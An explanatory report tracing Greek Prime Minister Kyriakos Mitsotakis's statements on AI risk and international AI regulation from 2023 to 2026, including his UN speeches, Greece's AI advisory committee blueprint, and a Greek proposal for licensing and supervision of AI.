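# Kyriakos Mitsotakis on AI risk and global AI rules, and what Greece has done

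## His UN speeches and first warnings about AI, 2023 to 2024

Kyriakos Mitsotakis has been prime minister of Greece since 2019 and leads the centre-right party New Democracy. He won a second term in 2023 and is the son of a former prime minister, Constantine Mitsotakis. From late 2023 he spoke regularly about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and by September 2026 he was calling for legally binding international rules. Such statements are easy to overrate. Naming a danger is a warning, and asking other governments or companies to deal with it is a call. Only a pledge commits Greece itself to a specific step that others can later check, and only a completed step counts as a result.

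He made several of his statements at the United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat. National leaders speak there each September in the general debate. They can raise a subject, back a proposal or announce a policy, but no vote follows and the speeches are not binding, even on the speaker's own country.

The Security Council is smaller and has more power. Its 15 members are responsible for international peace and security, and they can make decisions that bind every UN member, unless one of the five permanent members vetoes them. In 2023 Greece was still a candidate for the elected seat it holds in 2025 and 2026. Mitsotakis (2025) spoke from that seat at a Council meeting on AI.

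The EU adopted its main AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, and it applies directly in Greece. Duties under the Act increase with risk. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and requires only transparency, or nothing, for most other uses. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Negotiators were still working on the text when Mitsotakis began to comment on it. In November 2023 PromethEUs, a group of southern European think tanks, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that it expected them to seek a deal by the end of that year.

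### The General Assembly speech of September 2023

The three main concerns in his 2023 speech to the General Assembly were climate change, migration and Russia's war in Ukraine, not AI. In *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ speech at the 78th UN General Assembly*, Mitsotakis (2023) first complained that UN members' words never quite match their actions. On climate change, he described a fire in Evros, in north-east Greece, that had burned for almost two weeks that summer. Storm Daniel had then dropped more rain on Thessaly in a day than London gets in half a year (he said twice a full year's worth). He also asked for more legal migration routes and firmer joint action against smugglers, and raised the war in Ukraine near the end.

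The one new international proposal was a "global adaptation alliance". He meant a forum in which countries would share methods and find money to protect themselves from floods and fires now, alongside the slower work of cutting emissions. Greece would push for it at COP28, that year's UN climate conference. (COP stands for "conference of the parties", the yearly meeting of the states that have joined the UN climate convention. The term returns in his later remarks on AI.)

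The text of Mitsotakis's speech that Greece filed with the UN does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and the copy that the Greek foreign ministry posted on 22 September does not mention AI either. He came closest when he said he wanted to share better forecasting and modelling of natural disasters, and when he spoke of using advanced technology to catch smugglers at borders, both times presenting technology as helpful. The United Nations (2023) summary of the speech covers climate, migration, Türkiye and Cyprus, but not AI.

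### First remarks on AI, October 2023 to January 2024

Within a month, on 19 October, he announced an AI advisory committee in Athens. Greek Reporter (2023) quoted his office as wanting protection against "the dangers involved", which it did not specify. Newsio reported him as saying that AI was "not about the future but the present".

He was more specific on 30 November, at an event in Athens for Google's fifteenth anniversary in Greece, which Greek Reporter (2023) also covered. The official record, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Yossi Matias* (Prime Minister of Greece, 2023), contains his fullest remarks on AI from that year. He said the biggest danger was a lopsided agreement in which democracies accept rules that restrict their own AI, while other governments ignore them and use the technology as a geopolitical tool. He thought this was already happening. He wanted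 a global regulatory regime that included all the big players, among them the technology companies. He cited climate conferences as an example to avoid, because companies attend a COP but only governments make commitments there.

He also warned that AI threatened elections. It could now produce text, images and voices cheaply, he said, and could fake a politician more convincingly when more footage of them existed. With many countries voting in 2024, he asked the companies how they could help protect the democratic process and said they had an obligation to recognise the threat.

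Mitsotakis raised other worries as questions, without proposing a remedy or asking anyone to act. He asked whether people have a right to know if they are dealing with a machine, whether a job applicant screened by an algorithm deserves an explanation, and what happens to human memory and judgement when software takes over tasks such as reading a map. He had crossed the United States with paper maps thirty years earlier, and he wondered whether convenience would make people lose such skills.

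He was speaking as Google's guest, and he was as wary of bad regulation as of bad technology. He warned that politicians who do not understand large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may try to stop them, so politicians had a duty to educate themselves. He admitted that he had no clear answer on how to restrain AI without stifling innovation. He wanted Greece to become a "global thought centre" for the ethics of AI, though it would be hard to check whether it had become one.

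Mitsotakis discussed deepfakes again in January 2024 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In an interview with the editor of *Foreign Policy*, published by his office as *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Editor-of-Chief* (2024), he called the threat to elections "very, very real". He said governments, technology companies and civil society should work together to teach the public about fakes and find ways to spot them. He also feared that the gap in understanding between the people who build AI and those who regulate it was widening. His office reported in *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos* (2024) that he and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had discussed "the possibility of joint initiatives" against misinformation, but it reported no commitment from either side.

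### The Lyceum Project, June 2024

At a conference in Athens on 20 June 2024, Mitsotakis spoke about the people who make AI and why they make it. Before then, he had mostly described what bad actors might do with it. Oxford's AI ethics institute hosted the event with Stanford University, the World Human Forum and the Greek research centre Demokritos, according to the University of Oxford's *Greek PM speaks at Lyceum Conference*. The venue was next to the site of the Lyceum, Aristotle's school.

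Mitsotakis (2024) argued in *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis' speech at the conference "The Lyceum Project"* that markets now drive AI development. A few very large companies lead it for profit, with enough money to hire any bright researcher out of any university. Markets reward them for moving fast, which leaves little time to think about what they are building. He said this was probably the more benign version. In the other, states treat AI as a weapon against their geopolitical opponents in a "new Cold War", and they have no reason to pause either. He added that very few people understand how large language models work, and he was not sure that even the scientists who develop them fully grasp the implications. He did not believe that machines would take over and eliminate everyone, but he thought these other problems were reason enough for concern.

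This argument about incentives is broader than anything he had said about deepfakes. If it is right, the good intentions of one company or country change little, because whoever slows down loses ground to the others. It points towards some agreement among all the competitors, much like the regime he had sketched at the Google event. But he did not draw that conclusion at the Lyceum, where he mentioned Europe's "values-based approach" to regulation and did not ask any company or government to slow down.

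But he wanted AI to remain "a tool, not a colleague, not a friend, not a citizen", since people who recognise robots as fully independent may one day have to decide whether robots can vote. He also worried about trust, because communities build it through personal ties that people may not be able to form with machines. He returned to the applicant whose CV a program has screened, but said he was not judging the practice. His closest thing to a pledge was a promise that he and the advisory committee would fully support the conference, which he hoped would become an annual gathering.

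### The Summit of the Future and the Global Digital Compact

In September 2024 Mitsotakis gave two speeches at the UN in New York within five days, and only the second mentioned AI. He gave the first on 22 September at the Summit of the Future, where member states adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad political declaration on development, peace, climate and the reform of global institutions. In *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ address at the UN Summit of the Future*, Mitsotakis (2024) backed the Pact as a necessary first step and said Greece had been active in negotiating it. He singled out its paragraphs on maritime security and the protection of culture.

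The Pact covers AI in an annex, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which has better governance of AI as the last of its five objectives. The commitments under that objective, reproduced in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, include two new bodies: a scientific panel to assess the impact, risks and opportunities of AI, and a "Global Dialogue" in which governments and others discuss how to govern it. The General Assembly settled how both would work in August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), and the think tank IISD (2025) reported the formal launch of the dialogue a month later. By joining the consensus on the Pact, Greece therefore supported two bodies that can assess and discuss AI but can't impose rules on states or companies.

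### The General Assembly speech of September 2024

Four days after the summit, he raised AI before the General Assembly (Mitsotakis, 2024, *PM Kyriakos Mitsotakis addresses the 79th Session of the UN General Assembly*). Early in the speech, he told the other members that the world was growing less secure by the day. He listed conflicts, geopolitical division, the climate crisis, mass migration, rising inequality and "even the unchecked rise of Artificial Intelligence", and said that these challenges "jeopardize our present and our future". AI comes last in the list, and the word "even" suggests that he expected its inclusion to cause some surprise. He then said that the same threats held opportunities, and immediately called for stronger international cooperation and a reformed Security Council. That appeal included no proposal on AI.

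The proposal came at the end of the speech, after long passages on Gaza, Ukraine, Türkiye and the Balkans. He first described AI's benefits, comparing it to steam and electricity, then said it could also do "extraordinary harm". Malign actors might use it as a weapon of control, and people were already using it to make convincing deepfakes. He gave as much weight to the companies. He said a few of them had more economic power than most of the countries in the hall, and that those driving the technology were "essentially not accountable". The text that Greece filed with the United Nations (2024) omits the word "essentially".

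He again looked to climate diplomacy for a remedy, pointing out that states meet every year to discuss what each will contribute on climate change but had no such framework for AI. He said the EU was trying to fill that gap but could not do it alone. He praised *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report that an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General had presented days before, but did not single out any of its recommendations. For the Pact and the Digital Compact to have any effect, he said, governments "may need" to handle the rules for AI and its use "on a global footing". That might eventually mean "a COP for AI" that included technology companies as well as countries.

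Ten months earlier he had told Google's guests that the COP model would not work for AI. He had objected that companies have no real role at a COP, and his new proposal gives them one, so the two statements are more consistent than they seem. A climate COP brings together the parties to a treaty, but he named no AI treaty for states to join. He also did not say what the companies would be bound to do or whether they would have a vote. He used "may" and "eventually" in the key sentences, and he was asking other states to consider a forum, not demanding binding international rules. Greece did not offer to host the forum or to draft anything.

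He was firmer about children. He said AI-driven algorithms keep them on social media for as long as possible, and that heavy use is linked to depression, isolation and lost sleep. He compared the delay in acting to the 25 years it took to get seat belts into cars. He said other governments should follow Australia, which had announced an age limit for social media, and companies should put safety before profit or face "harsher regulatory responses". The only Greek measure he mentioned in this part of the speech was a ban on devices in schools from that year, which deals with phones rather than AI systems.

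Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 3 of UNGA79* (2024), a digest of what each country said about technology, called Greece a "prominent voice" on the day of the speech and reported the COP idea. The UN's own coverage, *Palestinian President Urges International Community to Hold Israel Accountable* (2024), put Mitsotakis's remarks on AI in its opening summary. Other governments shared his general complaint. Côte d'Ivoire warned about the lack of international regulation, and Mauritius wanted AI rules anchored in international law, a more legal demand than his. The United Kingdom and Costa Rica raised military uses of AI, which he left out. Malawi's president instead feared that some nations were already writing the rules to their own advantage.

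Back in Athens that November, Mitsotakis discussed AI with Andreas Stavropoulos, a member of the advisory committee (Prime Minister of Greece, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ discussion with Andreas Stavropoulos*, 2024). He noted that the AI Act binds Greece and asked what room it left for developing AI there, for instance through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. Someone had circulated a fake post in the name of his minister of state that same day, and he again wanted an "honest discussion" with the big platforms. At the Lyceum he had spoken of tremendous implications for the workforce, but he now expected no great loss of jobs in the short to medium term. He urged caution with children and teenagers in school, because nobody knows what these tools do to a developing brain. He said the committee's report was more or less ready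 and that he expected to receive it within a week.

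## The advisory committee and its 2024 blueprint

The advisory committee that Mitsotakis announced on 19 October 2023 met for the first time six days later. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Greece tackles Artificial Intelligence with team of experts*, reported that its members discussed teaching children about AI and improving public services such as health care, the courts and disaster response. They also discussed what Greece could contribute to wider negotiations on AI rules. Thirteen months later they gave Mitsotakis the blueprint, a report of about 150 pages with 48 numbered proposals.

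### Mandate, members and limits

The committee had no legal basis until January 2024, when Mitsotakis signed the decision *Σύσταση, συγκρότηση και λειτουργία Συμβουλευτικής Επιτροπής για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Establishment, composition and operation of an Advisory Committee for Artificial Intelligence"). The committee's aims were to help him prepare Greece to use AI in public policy and to help him deal with the consequences of rapid technical progress while protecting human rights and freedoms. Its tasks included finding fields in which Greece has a competitive advantage, combining ethical and regulatory rules with innovation, and promoting Greek positions in the European debate on AI law. It was also to propose protection against inequalities and dangers, which Mitsotakis again did not specify.

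The committee has no power to make decisions. It submits proposals to the prime minister, on its own initiative or at his request, and he can call its meetings. Members are unpaid, and the committee may not cost the state anything. Yannis Mastrogeorgiou, head of the government's long-term planning unit, the Special Secretariat of Foresight, coordinated the work.

Constantinos Daskalakis, a computer scientist at MIT, chaired the group of eleven. Three other members came from computer science in Greece, though one, Ioannis Pitas, left in April 2024. The group also included a data scientist from a Californian business school, a venture capitalist (Andreas Stavropoulos) and Greece's ambassador to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The remaining four were a constitutional lawyer, a philosopher of science, the vice-president of the national bioethics committee, and John Tasioulas,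 who teaches ethics and legal philosophy at Oxford. The mix was broad, but none of the eleven held a post in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced systems might escape human control or cause large-scale harm.

In the November 2024 conversation with Stavropoulos published by the Prime Minister of Greece, Mitsotakis said he had wanted a document that was "not just theoretical" and that found opportunities for AI companies and for better government. He also hoped to make Greece a leader in "smart AI regulation", and said people should see regulation as an opportunity as well as a barrier.

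The members split into four subcommittees, which met every week. According to *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation*, by Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, they interviewed more than 20 officials and more than 30 startup founders and representatives of large companies, along with researchers and foreign experts. They also surveyed 21 startups and held two workshops with big Greek firms. The blueprint's account of these consultations mentions no trade unions or consumer groups. The Greek branch of Accenture, a consulting firm, supplied technical and operational support free of charge. This saved public money but also gave a company that sells AI services a role in preparing national advice on AI.

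### Business, education and government

The committee's main argument is economic. It says Greece is a "relative latecomer" to AI and should therefore concentrate on fields where it has an advantage or a pressing need, such as shipping, tourism, culture and climate adaptation. Daskalakis and colleagues call their strategy one of "existential importance to Greece". Here "existential" refers to what Greece would lose by falling behind, rather than to threats to human survival, its usual meaning in debates about AI risk.

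Chapter 3, on innovation and business, has 18 proposals, more than any other chapter. The committee argued that companies put their AI work where skilled people are, and that Greece trains such people and then loses them. People of Greek origin made up 11% of the European researchers who gave talks at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. To bring some of them back, the committee recommended that Greece simplify tax breaks for people who move there and let highly trained conscripts do technical work as a form of military service. It also recommended giving foreign experts faster visas and offering companies cheaper computing and access to public data, such as data on fires and floods.

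The committee also proposed a government "concierge service" to help the largest technology companies open research centres in Greece. Two months earlier, Mitsotakis had told the General Assembly that those driving the technology were "essentially not accountable". The committee suggested one condition, that companies winning large public contracts could be required to spend part of the money on research in Greece. That would bring in investment but wouldn't make the companies more accountable.

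In chapter 4, on education and research, the committee proposed three levels of AI teaching in schools. All pupils would learn to use AI tools and think about privacy, bias and false information. Those with a strong interest would go on to programming and machine learning, and a third level would cover the mathematics. The committee wanted schools to bring AI tools into lessons "cautiously and methodically", because nobody yet fully understands their effects on learning and well-being. Mitsotakis had urged the same caution a week before he received the report. But in the same proposal, the committee recommended AI tools that monitor pupils' mental health, and simpler data-protection procedures to make such uses easier.

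Chapter 6, on AI in government, is the longest. It includes plans for better disaster forecasts, searchable court decisions, software that spots tax fraud, and a national health record that researchers can use to build AI models. The committee thought the most useful early defence applications would be in border protection, intelligence analysis and civil protection. It called for safety tests of military systems but did not discuss autonomous weapons.

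The committee warned that predictions based on police databases could entrench bias, and it attached twelve guidelines for AI projects. The first is to check that the problem needs AI at all. Another is to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which addresses one of the questions Mitsotakis raised at the Google event in 2023. Under the guidelines, a trained person should also step in when an automated system fails or someone appeals against its decision. These are sensible precautions for a hospital or tax office, but they are advice, and the committee did not propose to make all of them law.

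### The six flagship projects

The committee chose six projects for the government to carry out first. It set no budget or completion date for any of them.

1. Greece would become a model for how a state manages data and plans for AI. A chief AI strategy officer, preferably in the prime minister's office, would set priorities. A Data and AI Office, preferably in the Ministry of Digital Governance, would catalogue public data, control access to it and build the systems. The project also includes regulatory sandboxes and "safe harbours", which shield companies from liability, under set conditions, when they test AI in real settings.

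2. An "AI Center of Excellence" would combine a graduate school with a research institute, and teach ethics and philosophy as well as computing. It would have its own law to protect its independence, and a "substantial endowment" topped up with public, European, industry and charitable money. The committee suggested setting it up with a well-known foreign university but named neither a partner nor a sum.

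3. A central online platform would offer AI courses and host competitions. Experts from universities and companies would write the material and earn money according to how much people used it, while the state would subsidise access for groups such as students. The committee did not say who would run the platform.

4. Greece would compete for an "AI Factory", a European scheme that builds a hub for AI companies around a supercomputer. Startups there would get subsidised time on Daedalus, a Greek supercomputer that the committee expected to be ready in 2025. The government had already applied by the time the blueprint came out, as Mitsotakis had told Stavropoulos a week earlier, so this recommendation backed an existing plan.

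5. A Greek language and culture data space would collect good Greek material and license it for AI training. The committee's reason was that systems such as ChatGPT work noticeably worse in Greek than in English and draw most of what they know from other cultures. It thought a "suitable institution" might supervise the collection, but did not choose one.

6. A global forum on AI ethics would teach the public and host a high-level international meeting every year. An observatory would track how AI affects democracy around the world. The forum would work with the Center of Excellence, but the committee did not say who would run either body.

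The sixth project is closest to Mitsotakis's hopes for Greece as a centre of AI ethics. The committee cites the white paper from the Lyceum conference, which Tasioulas co-wrote. The forum would be for discussion, though, and states would not negotiate rules there.

### Regulation and risk

Chapter 5, on regulation, takes up about 12 of the report's 150 pages and contains seven of its 48 proposals. Safety gets slightly more attention than that, since other chapters also contain safeguards, though parts of chapter 5 are about attracting business.

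The blueprint's most concrete proposal is an independent National AI Supervisory Authority, which the committee wanted the government to set up within a year. The authority would supervise AI systems, advise lawmakers and balance human rights against innovation. It would need experts from many fields and strict protection from political influence. The AI Act already required Greece to have such a body, so the committee was mainly adding detail. Existing regulators, such as the data protection authority, would keep their power to impose penalties, and the new authority would only give opinions in their fields.

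The committee also wanted the data protection authority to take charge of access to information, so that companies could not use privacy as an excuse to withhold important data. It wanted Greece to apply the AI Act quickly and clearly, and to choose the "business-friendly end of the spectrum" where the Act leaves national governments a choice. But Daskalakis and colleagues also warned that the Act may have "structural limitations" in protecting fundamental rights, and asked Greek lawmakers to address these with tools such as impact assessments. They did not say which goal should take priority if better protection made Greece less attractive to companies.

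Two proposals deal with democracy and information. The committee named deepfakes, disinformation and political messages targeted at individuals as threats to democracy, and called for research into how serious they are. It called for clear rules on using AI to spread information, but did not draft a specific rule against deepfakes. It wanted the state and media organisations to share responsibility for enforcing standards, and the broadcasting regulator to gain technical expertise. It also saw benefits for democracy, since AI can summarise large public consultations and support citizens' assemblies.

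In the chapter's last proposal, on work, the committee called for incentives for retraining and strong oversight of software that hires, monitors or dismisses people. It also wanted clear rules on when AI developers may use copyrighted work and how they should pay for it. Its figures on jobs are hard to reconcile. Chapter 4 cites a Google study in which 6% of Greek jobs may face partial or full displacement. In chapter 5, the committee expects AI to affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, about half of them through weaker demand, lower wages or job losses. The two estimates cover different places and kinds of harm, but a government planning for retraining would need to know which one to use.

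The committee did not discuss loss of human control over advanced AI, or catastrophic misuse such as help building biological weapons. It used "human oversight" to mean people checking and correcting particular systems. Its discussion of the most powerful models was mainly about false content, bias, copyright and poor Greek. It also left out the race between companies and states that Mitsotakis had described at the Lyceum five months earlier, except to note "fierce competition" in the industry.

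There is a reasonable case for these omissions because, by the committee's own account, large companies outside Greece do most of the leading research, and a Greek regulator could do little about how they build their systems. But that is also why international rules matter. One of the committee's eight guiding principles is that no state can regulate AI effectively alone, and it called cooperation through the EU, the UN and the OECD "vitally important". Yet it made only two recommendations based on this principle in chapter 5. Greece should work with other countries on common standards against disinformation, and it "should consider the timely ratification" of the treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. This is the blueprint's only recommendation to join binding international rules beyond the EU.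 The committee did not take up the "COP for AI" that Mitsotakis had suggested in September.

### How the government received it

Committee members presented their recommendations to Mitsotakis on 25 November 2024. Proto Thema's *Six flagship projects for Artificial Intelligence in Greece* (2024) listed the government's aims as a more efficient public sector, better education and health care, stronger defence and new tools for civil protection. High-tech investment was a central subject of the meeting, according to Naftemporiki's *High-Level Advisory Committee on AI proposes 6 flagship projects*.

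Mitsotakis had treated the report as national policy before he received it. According to Business Daily's *Kiriakos Mitsotakis*, he told a European commissioner that Greece would soon complete its AI strategy and that he would receive it within weeks. But the committee can only advise, and DataGuidance's *Greece*, a notice from a legal information service, calls the blueprint a "national policy proposal". The US International Trade Administration's *Greece National AI Strategy* uses firmer language, describing a "national vision" that Greece is already putting into practice. Yet no law or cabinet decision appears to have adopted the whole blueprint when it came out, so ministers could take up some proposals and drop others. Mitsotakis had not promised to carry them out. He had told Stavropoulos only that the challenge would be to have "the proper governance" to implement many of the committee's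 suggestions.

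## His calls for international AI rules, 2025 to 2026

Greece took its elected seat on the Security Council in January 2025, which gave Mitsotakis a second UN forum for discussing AI. That April, Greece, France and South Korea organised an Arria-formula meeting on AI, an informal meeting in which Council members discuss a topic without making formal decisions. The meeting made Greece one of the countries pushing the Council to discuss AI, and Mitsotakis presented the Council's September debate as a continuation of it.

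### The Security Council speech of September 2025

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency that month, called an open debate on AI and international peace and security for 24 September. The main aim was to discuss how to reduce AI's risks and make the most of its benefits, according to *The artificial intelligence we want*, a summary by the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC).

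Mitsotakis argued in *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ speech at the event* that AI is "not just another tool" because the same technology can both strengthen and destabilise countries. He said it could help peacekeepers, improve early-warning systems and speed up humanitarian relief. He also warned that in the wrong hands it could spread disinformation, amplify cyberattacks and "lower the threshold for escalation and conflict". He did not explain how, but one common concern is that automated systems leave leaders less time to check an alarm before they respond. Another is that governments may start fights more readily when they risk machines instead of soldiers.

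He then said that "malign actors" were racing ahead with AI, so "we, too, must responsibly invest in defence and security applications". The written text he submitted through Greece's UN mission, *Security Council High-Level Open Debate* (Mitsotakis, 2025), has "military AI capabilities" where he said only "AI capabilities", and "defensive" where he said "defence". He may have misspoken, but "defensive" suggests protection against attack, while "defence" can cover anything that armed forces use.

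He said this investment must follow international law and maintain human oversight. He didn't say whether oversight meant approving each strike or only being able to switch a system off. He also denied that he was calling for a new arms race. But any government can give the same reason for its own military AI, and at the Lyceum conference a year earlier he had warned that states which treat AI as a weapon have no reason to pause.

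Mitsotakis said that past generations had built institutions for nuclear energy, nuclear weapons and arms control, and that governments now had to develop "new mechanisms" for AI. He said these would need international cooperation, transparency and a renewed commitment to the UN Charter, but he did not describe the mechanisms themselves. He praised several existing efforts, including two summits on military AI in The Hague and Seoul, an American declaration on the same subject, and the 2025 AI summit in Paris, all of which produced voluntary commitments.

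He also called the UN Secretary-General's first report on military AI a milestone. Since 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had been asking states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning lethal weapons that work without human control. Mitsotakis did not mention the proposed treaty, although it would have made the human oversight he called for legally binding.

Mitsotakis's boldest statement was that the UN Security Council "must rise to govern the age of AI". The Council can bind all states, as it did in 2004, when resolution 1540 required them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could pass a similar resolution on AI, but he did not ask for one.

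### The General Assembly speech of September 2025

Two days later he spoke to the General Assembly and reminded it that he had warned about AI the year before. This time he listed mostly social and economic dangers. In *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ speech at the 80th Session*, he said that without safeguards AI could harm children's mental health, flood public debate with disinformation, cause "massive displacements in the job market" and concentrate immense power in a few multinational companies. In November 2024 he had expected no great loss of jobs in the short to medium term. He gave no figures or timescale in 2025, so it is unclear whether he had changed his forecast or was describing a more distant risk.

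Mitsotakis welcomed the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue, which he said laid the foundations of "a global architecture" for AI. He did not repeat his suggestion of a "COP for AI". His new position was more modest, since the UN had already agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue, and neither can impose rules.

He called children's mental health the most urgent task, and said societies were running a "massive unsupervised experiment" on young brains. Most of this repeated his 2024 complaint about social media, but he added that parents did not want their children to share intimate thoughts with a chatbot. He wanted digital technology to follow health and safety rules like any other industry.

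He made a specific proposal, an EU-wide "Digital Age of Majority" below which children could not use digital platforms. He said 13 member states supported it and the European Commission was examining it. He did not give the age in his speech. Such a limit could become binding law, unlike anything he proposed for military AI. The Commission would first have to propose the law, and most EU laws need the European Parliament's approval and the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, so 13 supporters would not be enough. An age limit would protect children from some uses of AI but would not affect how companies build the most powerful systems.

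### The Pnyx and San Francisco, July to September 2026

On 16 July 2026 Mitsotakis discussed AI with Hemant Taneja, chief executive of the American investment firm General Catalyst, on the Pnyx, the hill where the citizens of ancient Athens met to vote. Endeavor Greece, which supports entrepreneurs, held the event. Mitsotakis recalled that the Athenians had chosen to decide their own future without a monarch and knew democracy had weaknesses as well as strengths.

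This time, as News.gr (2026) reported, he warned that AI was developing so fast that it created dangers for work, social cohesion, education and human relationships. He admitted that even policymakers found it difficult to keep up. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to regulate AI by law. The EU took more than three years to adopt the AI Act after its first draft, and ChatGPT came out midway through.

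Mitsotakis had worried about education on other occasions too. Ta Nea's *Mitsotakis says Europe can build its own powerful AI models* lists two significant risks that he named: students' uncontrolled use of AI tools, and sophisticated misinformation campaigns that could influence democratic processes. But on the Pnyx he also promoted Greece as a place to test and produce new technology. He said the government wanted to work with large AI companies on pilot projects and would keep its national AI strategy up to date.

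He spent two days in San Francisco that September, shortly before the General Assembly. His planned programme included contacts with the chipmaker Nvidia and with Tesla, and a speech at Stanford University, according to Sofokleousin.gr (2026). He also gave a public interview to Connie Loizos, editor of the technology site TechCrunch. iefimerida.gr's *Μητσοτάκης από Silicon Valley* (2026) led with his hopes for a third term and his pleasure that Greece was no longer seen as Europe's black sheep.

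At another event, with Greek technology founders, he said the United States would shape the future of AI, Athens Voice (2026) reported. If he is right, rules that leave out the United States will have limited reach. The EU can set conditions for American companies that sell in Europe, as the AI Act does, but it has much less influence over what they build and use at home.

### A call for strict regulation, September 2026

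Mitsotakis then told the General Assembly in New York that the world was in an "extremely dangerous" period. He called for stronger international cooperation, more respect for international law and stricter regulation of AI, according to Sofokleousin.gr (2026). LiFO (2026) also reported that he demanded strict regulation, and Cretalive (2026) highlighted his warning about uncontrolled AI. Two years earlier, he had told the same audience only that governments "may need" to handle AI rules globally.

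AI was not the main subject of the speech. He made security at sea a central topic and praised the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as the "binding legal framework" within which states can settle disputes peacefully. He was describing an existing treaty, but his praise shows that he sees binding law as a practical way to manage conflicts between states.

He returned to AI on 27 September in his weekly Sunday post, which News 24/7 (2026) quoted. He wrote that he had met people in San Francisco on the front line of a technological revolution, and that history held an important lesson for them. When nuclear energy appeared, people realised that besides knowing how the technology worked, they needed "rules, institutions, oversight and international cooperation" to manage its potential and its dangers. He wrote that the same question now arose for AI.

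Carassava (2026), in *Mitsotakis Calls for Global AI Regulation, Reaffirms Turkey Dialogue*, summarised Mitsotakis's post as a call for "binding international regulation of artificial intelligence". Mitsotakis did not use the word "binding" in his comparison with nuclear energy, but Carassava's reading is reasonable because governments control nuclear technology partly through treaties and inspections that states are legally obliged to accept. However, many nuclear safety standards are voluntary, so the comparison alone does not show which parts of an AI agreement he would make compulsory.

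### The foreign minister's proposal

The foreign minister, George Gerapetritis, rather than Mitsotakis, made the most detailed Greek proposal. He presented it in New York during the same week of the General Assembly, at an event on AI and security that Greece organised with India. Capital.gr (2026) reported that he called for a strong international framework with rules on licensing, supervision and sanctions, and for an international body to monitor how AI develops. According to Lykavitos (2026), he also said people should not be under the "illusion" that those working in AI can really regulate themselves.

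Licensing would be the biggest change, because developers would need a regulator's permission before building or releasing certain products. Most current AI rules let companies go ahead without permission as long as they meet certain duties. An international agency could issue the licences, or national regulators could issue them under a common standard. With national regulators, companies might move to the country with the weakest checks, and the monitoring body would have to watch the regulators as well as the companies.

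Mitsotakis has publicly backed only some of this plan. He endorsed supervision in his weekly review, using the same Greek word as Gerapetritis. He also called for institutions, which could include a monitoring body, though he did not ask for a specific one. He does not appear to have endorsed licensing or international sanctions. In 2024 he threatened technology companies with "harsher regulatory responses" over children's safety, but he did not propose an international penalty. Gerapetritis speaks for the government abroad, so other countries may fairly treat his proposal as Greek policy, though a prime minister can more easily drop details he has never repeated himself.

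Lykavitos (2026) reported that Finance Minister Kyriakos Pierrakakis told the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman in a discussion on 1 October that no country could regulate AI alone. Pierrakakis said the challenge was to limit AI's risks while releasing its potential, which would require states to redesign their institutions.

Greece had one more chance to raise the subject in the Security Council when it held the presidency in October 2026. Mitsotakis had told the General Assembly that maritime security, including the challenges from emerging technologies, would remain a high priority that month. On 29 October the Council held an open debate on how cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks threaten shipping, and how new technology can protect it, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Greece followed through on its priority, but the debate was far narrower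 than one about AI rules in general.

### How his position changed

| Occasion | Dangers he named | What he wanted | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, September 2024 | Deepfakes, AI as a weapon of control, unaccountable companies | Possibly a "COP for AI" with states and companies | Not specified |
| Security Council, September 2025 | Disinformation, cyberattacks, easier escalation | "New mechanisms", and responsible investment in military AI | Not specified |
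| General Assembly, September 2025 | Harm to children, disinformation, job losses, corporate power | The UN panel and dialogue, and a European age limit | Advisory for the UN bodies; potentially binding for the age limit |
| General Assembly and weekly review, September 2026 | Uncontrolled AI, with risks that call for nuclear-style controls | Strict regulation, institutions and oversight | Binding, in Carassava's summary |

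Mitsotakis's list of dangers grew between 2024 and 2025, mainly because he added military escalation and the effect on jobs. His remedy changed more in 2026, when he moved from a yearly conference, where governments can make promises, to oversight, which requires someone to check whether they keep them. He moved towards stronger rules over these two years but became less specific about who would take part. In 2024 he had at least said that technology companies should sit alongside states.

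### Enforcement and the largest AI powers

The comparison with nuclear energy shows how hard enforcement would be. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It reports violations to the Security Council, where a single veto can block a penalty. An AI monitoring body that worked the same way could hardly act against the United States or China, since both have a veto.

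It would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. Uranium is physical and difficult to produce, whereas anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it like any other file. Inspectors would do better to watch the training of the largest models, which requires huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Governments could count those chips and ask what their owners use them for. This would miss smaller systems, such as those used to make deepfakes, so it would do little about the danger Mitsotakis has mentioned most often.

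At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Mitsotakis said the Council must govern the age of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, later told the same meeting that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Even a treaty outside the Council would bind only the countries that joined it. Neither the United States nor Türkiye, for example, has joined the law of the sea convention that Mitsotakis praised in 2026.

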